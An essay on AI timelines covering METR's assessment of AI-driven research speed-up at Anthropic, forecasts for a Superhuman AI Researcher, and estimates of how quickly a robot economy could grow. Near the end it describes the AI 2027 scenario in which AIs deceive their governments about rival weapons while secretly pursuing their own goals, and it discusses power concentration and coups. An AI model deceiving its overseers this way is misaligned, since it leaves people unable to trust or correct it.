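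Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

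There is still some reason to trust METR's judgement, because its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

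### From the assessment to 2027

Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. This is close to a simple calculation from METR's rate of 1.9 times the old pace, an increase of 0.9. Adding 80% of that increase to the old pace gives about 1.7. They estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

For overall progress to speed up 1.7-fold, researchers must speed up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the case where overall progress doubles in speed. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up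 in labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
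| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming AI software can keep improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

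The extrapolations mostly leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. The last method includes that acceleration. When the forecasters also kept only the runs with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, this method gave later dates, because those runs grew more slowly.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods draw on the same few sources: METR's estimate, staff self-reports and Anthropic's own figures on automation. If the estimate of AI's share of the acceleration is too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The filtered model has another weakness, because it selects unusual runs from a model that had just failed. The unfiltered model had made such a large speed-up very unlikely, and the group has not settled why it failed.

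### The case against 2027

The most direct challenge to METR's 80% is that compute for research experiments may have grown faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic would have been foolish not to give its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive. In one model of AI research, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helps no more than before. A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), calculates that AI's share then drops below half. By the same simple arithmetic as before, AI's contribution would be less than about 1.45-fold.

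The source of the extra speed matters for Kokotajlo's original question. If the speed comes mostly from AI's work, it should grow as AI improves, but if it comes largely from buying more experiments, it depends on the same growth in spending that he expected to run out.

Tadepalli also doubts the self-reports. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at 12-fold. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3-fold, which would accelerate overall progress by only 10 to 12%. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Tadepalli expects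 the true effect to be higher. But that help would have to be very large to bring the speed-up close to sevenfold.

Tests of AI working alone also suggest that full automation is some way off. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, the AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best agents achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The sample is small, since the test covered only one invention. The result is compatible with METR's findings, because AI can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. But a Superhuman AI Researcher has to be able to replace them, and the 2027 forecast leaves little time for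 AI to improve that much.

The step from automated research to AGI is uncertain too. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Tadepalli points out that its findings don't show whether automated AI research would quickly produce expert-level AI in other fields. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

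Some sceptics differ from Kokotajlo only slightly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, he adds that he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slowed development.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees more. He debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In the debate itself, Erdil said 10 to 20% over the next three years.

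Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. An explosion would require better AI to repeatedly find ways to use the same resources far more efficiently, so that ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a long chain of improvements. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that progress would accelerate a lot once AI had taken over the research, and that weaknesses such as poor data efficiency would then "melt away relatively quickly".

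Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he too expects fast progress in the near term. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

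## How superintelligent AI could build a robot economy in about a year

If an intelligence explosion happens, Kokotajlo expects it to stay inside a few companies at first. These companies are trying to automate AI research before law or other office work, so he thinks most people's jobs will have changed little when the first superintelligent AIs appear. This order of events assumes that AI can keep improving without much more computing power, which Erdil doubts. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that if smarter AI needs ever more chips and chip factories, AI and the economy will have to grow together over decades.

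The owners of such an AI would want machines that can act in the physical world, to make money, fix roads or beat China. Kokotajlo expects the build-up to begin with human labour. Millions of people would take jobs in special economic zones, where governments waive most of the usual regulations. The AI would watch through each worker's phone and explain which part goes where, making the worker a kind of "moist robot".

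Meanwhile the company would buy car factories or partner with their owners, because robots use much the same materials and components as cars. Some of the robots would look like people, but the company would also want mining robots, construction robots, self-driving vehicles and machine tools. Together these could build more factories, which would make more robots.

In the AI 2027 ending where humanity loses control, Kokotajlo and colleagues have the zones start up around mid-2028 and produce a million new robots a month by the end of that year. In the other ending, OpenBrain starts buying factories in February 2028, and AI 2027 projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. That estimate assumes one robot per car, which is cautious for humanoids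 because they weigh far less than a two-ton car. Reaching a million a month would still take many more factories or several robots for each car.

### How far away a million robots a month is

According to CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than all other countries combined. The world total was therefore below 590,000, so a million robots a month would be at least twenty times the 2024 rate.

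Humanoid robot production starts from a much lower level but is growing fast. Companies shipped just over 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. They shipped about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to the research firm Smart Analytics Global, cited in GDN Online (2026). The firm expects shipments of 60,000 in all of 2026 and half a million a year by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Bank of America expected 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million a year by 2030.

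AI 2027 assumed that by 2027 companies such as Tesla would have large fleets of robots and the factories to make them. So far the large producers are Chinese. They accounted for more than 97% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most in 2025. China Daily's *Optimized, primed, next-gen robots start rollout* reports that Tesla is aiming for a capacity of 100,000 a month by 2027. An American build-up would probably start with less manufacturing experience than the scenario assumed.

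It is also unclear how many of these robots do useful work. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* finds that entertainment, data collection and research made up over 60%. The two firms may classify the same robots differently, since a robot that dances at a shop opening arguably counts as both entertainment and commercial use.

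### Wartime speed, multiplied by five

Kokotajlo's team estimated how long the build-up would take by looking at how fast countries converted their industry in wartime and guessing that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster.

He told Rodriguez that American aircraft production grew by "orders of magnitude" in the Second World War. In a comment on Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, he wrote that output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled every year. Total military aircraft output grew more slowly. American factories built about 6,000 in 1940, 48,000 in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944, an eightfold rise in two years followed by a doubling over the next two.

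His other example, Ukrainian drones, is weaker evidence. Ukraine does make millions of drones, but Kokotajlo was only guessing when he said it made a few hundred a year at the start of the war. Most of the drones are also small aircraft that Ukrainians assemble largely from imported parts, whereas a robot economy would have to make more of its own parts.

Going from 60,000 humanoids a year to a million a month is a 200-fold increase. At the wartime pace in Kokotajlo's comment, the first tenfold takes one to two years and the remaining twentyfold a little over four, for a total of five to six years. At five times that speed it takes 13 to 15 months, so his estimate of about a year roughly follows from his premises. With the slower aircraft figures, the same calculation gives a little over two years, so the result depends more on the fivefold speedup than on which historical pace is used.

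Kokotajlo's argument for "five" starts from differences between people. The best industrialists seem to build things up much faster than very good ones, who are well ahead of the average. He infers that even the best are not close to any natural limit. A superintelligence is by definition far better than the best humans, so it should outpace them by at least as much as they outpace their strongest rivals. If Elon Musk is twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and a superintelligence is at least twice as fast as Musk, then it is at least four times as fast as those industrialists, and the team guessed five.

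Kokotajlo admits that he has no data on the differences between people. His example is Musk's SpaceX, which he says has moved several times faster than its rivals. But he picked a company that succeeded, and its speed also came partly from its designs, its funding and its willingness to lose rockets.

Data on ordinary factories show smaller differences. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses these data in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. American plants at the 90th percentile of their industry produce about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. However, these figures measure how efficiently people run a factory, while Kokotajlo is talking about how quickly they can build one. The figures also give little information about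 the very best performers, who matter most to his argument.

It is harder to defend the claim that these large differences mean no limit is near. Most people could go faster, but the fastest may already be close to what the materials allow. Concrete needs time to harden, and a new chip factory needs time before most of its chips work. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, as Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut construction time to three to six months. That would be about four times as fast as usual, slightly below the team's figure of five. But building twice as fast as Tesla would take under three months, just below his range.

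A footnote to AI 2027 gives a better argument for five. Musk can closely supervise only a few projects, but a million copies of a superintelligence could guide every worker and track every supplier's deliveries at once. If they brought every building site up to the standard of today's best, the whole economy could speed up several times, even if nobody built a factory much faster than Tesla did.

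### How quickly robots could make more robots

Once robots do most of the work, growth depends on how long the robot economy takes to double. AI 2027 says that at the end of 2028, a fully autonomous version of the zones' economy would double in about a year, and somewhat faster with help from the human economy. It bases this partly on Tesla's Shanghai factory, which produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons itself. The comparison is crude because it leaves out the mines, steelworks and machine tools that the factory depends on.

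*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them. Binder uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each one needs. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If machines could do all the work, most output could go into making more machines. Binder calculates that the economy could then double about once a year, even with the production methods of 2017. With methods better suited to cheap robot labour, he calculates a doubling time of four to eight months.

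Those rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and robots, and Binder expects the transition from today's economy to take several years. In his model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Binder assumes no superintelligence or new technology, whereas Kokotajlo assumes both, which probably explains much of the difference between their timelines.

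Other estimates fall in a similar range. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully autonomous robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd thinks converted car factories could make a billion robots a year within five years, but that it could also take much longer. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review from Epoch AI, concludes that growth about ten times as fast as today's, enough to double output every two or three years, is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

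These estimates are not entirely independent of Kokotajlo's. AI 2027 cites earlier work by Forethought that its authors "basically agree with", and Davidson commented on Binder's work. Binder's tables still give separate support for doubling about once a year, though not for a build-up in one year, which depends on superintelligence making a large difference.

Kokotajlo thinks doubling times could eventually become much shorter. Grass doubles every few weeks and algae in a few hours, using little more than sunlight and water, so he argues that a robot economy could in principle do the same. He calls this an upper bound on the speed of growth, but it only shows that growth this fast is physically possible. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, so machines might be able to go faster still.

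But unlike a blade of grass, which only has to make more grass, a robot economy has to make steel, motors and computer chips, and nobody knows whether any machinery could produce all of these in a few weeks. Kokotajlo acknowledges that size also matters. An engineer commenting on Binder's series estimated that factories a fifth of the normal size could double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster on a smaller scale.

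Going from one million robots to one billion takes almost exactly ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024.

| Doubling time | Basis for the figure | Time from one million to one billion |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Binder, and Davidson and Hadshar, with existing technology | Ten years |
| Six months | The middle of Binder's faster range | Five years |
| One month | Close to the engineer's estimate for small factories | Ten months |
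| Two weeks | Roughly the growth of grass | Twenty weeks |

In practice the doubling time would change. Power would be one constraint. Binder assumes that a working robot uses about a kilowatt, so a million robots would need a gigawatt, the output of one large power station, and a billion would need more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. Energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*.

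The growth in AI 2027 requires the shorter doubling times sooner than its figures for 2028 suggest. If production doubled yearly from a million robots a month at the end of 2028, it would reach only a little over two million a month by early 2030. But in the scenario, robots and factories fill all the zones and large parts of the ocean by then. For that to happen, the doubling time would have to fall to something like weeks during 2029.

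### Objections to the build-up

Rodriguez objected that robotics is notoriously hard, because movements people find easy are difficult to teach to a machine. Kokotajlo replied that the human body proves machines capable of these movements are possible, and that a superintelligence would by definition learn to control them at least as quickly as a person would.

The history of automation partly supports him. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* recounts that General Motors tried to build a factory without workers in the 1980s, but the robots couldn't tell car models apart. Better AI would solve that problem. Binder adds that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so the hardware has long been good enough for many jobs. But McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* also lists cost and the difficulty of running for long periods without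 breaking down among the remaining obstacles. Even a superintelligent designer would need time to find out which parts wear out.

When Rodriguez asked how much regulation, lobbying and slow adoption would delay things, Kokotajlo answered, "Enormously. That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027." He thinks his estimate already includes such delays, because countries had to overcome them in wartime too. This is only partly convincing, because wartime governments push rules and opponents aside. The wartime record includes only the delays that remain when a country is determined to act quickly, and they would be longer if governments felt less urgency.

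Kokotajlo had looked into claims that particular minerals would run out, though he couldn't remember which minerals, and found none that came close to changing his conclusion. Binder, who has checked this more carefully, estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would require two to three times as much equipment as today over the first several doublings. But mining is such a small part of the economy that this would lengthen a doubling time of ten or eleven months by only about a week. Oil is more of a problem, because an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would push the doubling time closer to two years.

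Chips could be a more serious limit than metals. One commenter on Binder's work argued that the most advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that extra money might not get them built fast enough. Binder thought this was unlikely because chips make up a small share of the equipment a robot economy needs, but he had not studied it in detail.

The estimate depends on leaders treating the build-up with the urgency of a war. Kokotajlo thinks they will once they have superintelligent advisers, because a country that held back while its rival built an army of robots would be at the rival's mercy. By Binder's figures, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. China already treats robotics as a national priority, and MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says the country is "staking its future on this technology". Investors would also have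 reason to hurry, because a $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

But leaders would need to trust the advice. In AI 2027, the American AI tells the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing, while both secretly pursue their own goals. Leaders who suspected this might slow down, and Kokotajlo hopes they will make a deal. The person who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly noted that Binder's calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

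### Who would control an economy without workers

Whoever controlled a robot economy would not need people to run factories or fill armies, as even dictators have until now. Kokotajlo considers this one of the main dangers of the build-up. Binder compares it to states that live off oil, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Full automation could put every government in that position. According to the AI 2027 appendix on power grabs, once robots are stronger than the human army, a coup no longer requires soldiers who are willing to fight.

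Kokotajlo also expects only a few companies to control the AIs, because training the best models takes huge data centres that few others can afford. He says that if one to five companies each ran one to three leading models, in perhaps a million copies each, there would be "basically 10 minds" making the important decisions. This counts all the copies of a model as one mind, which is reasonable only if they share goals and can work together. In one ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain cuts half a million copies off from their shared memory, and they contradict each other when questioned.

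Nobody can yet reliably choose what the superintelligent AIs will value, because researchers don't know how to give an AI a specific set of goals. If they learn how, Kokotajlo fears that a chief executive, or at most a hundred or so people, will make the choice for everyone. He would rather let the whole population vote on the AIs' values, so that people keep some power even when the economy no longer needs their work. Without something like that vote, he expects those few AIs to control both the robot armies and what people read on their phones.
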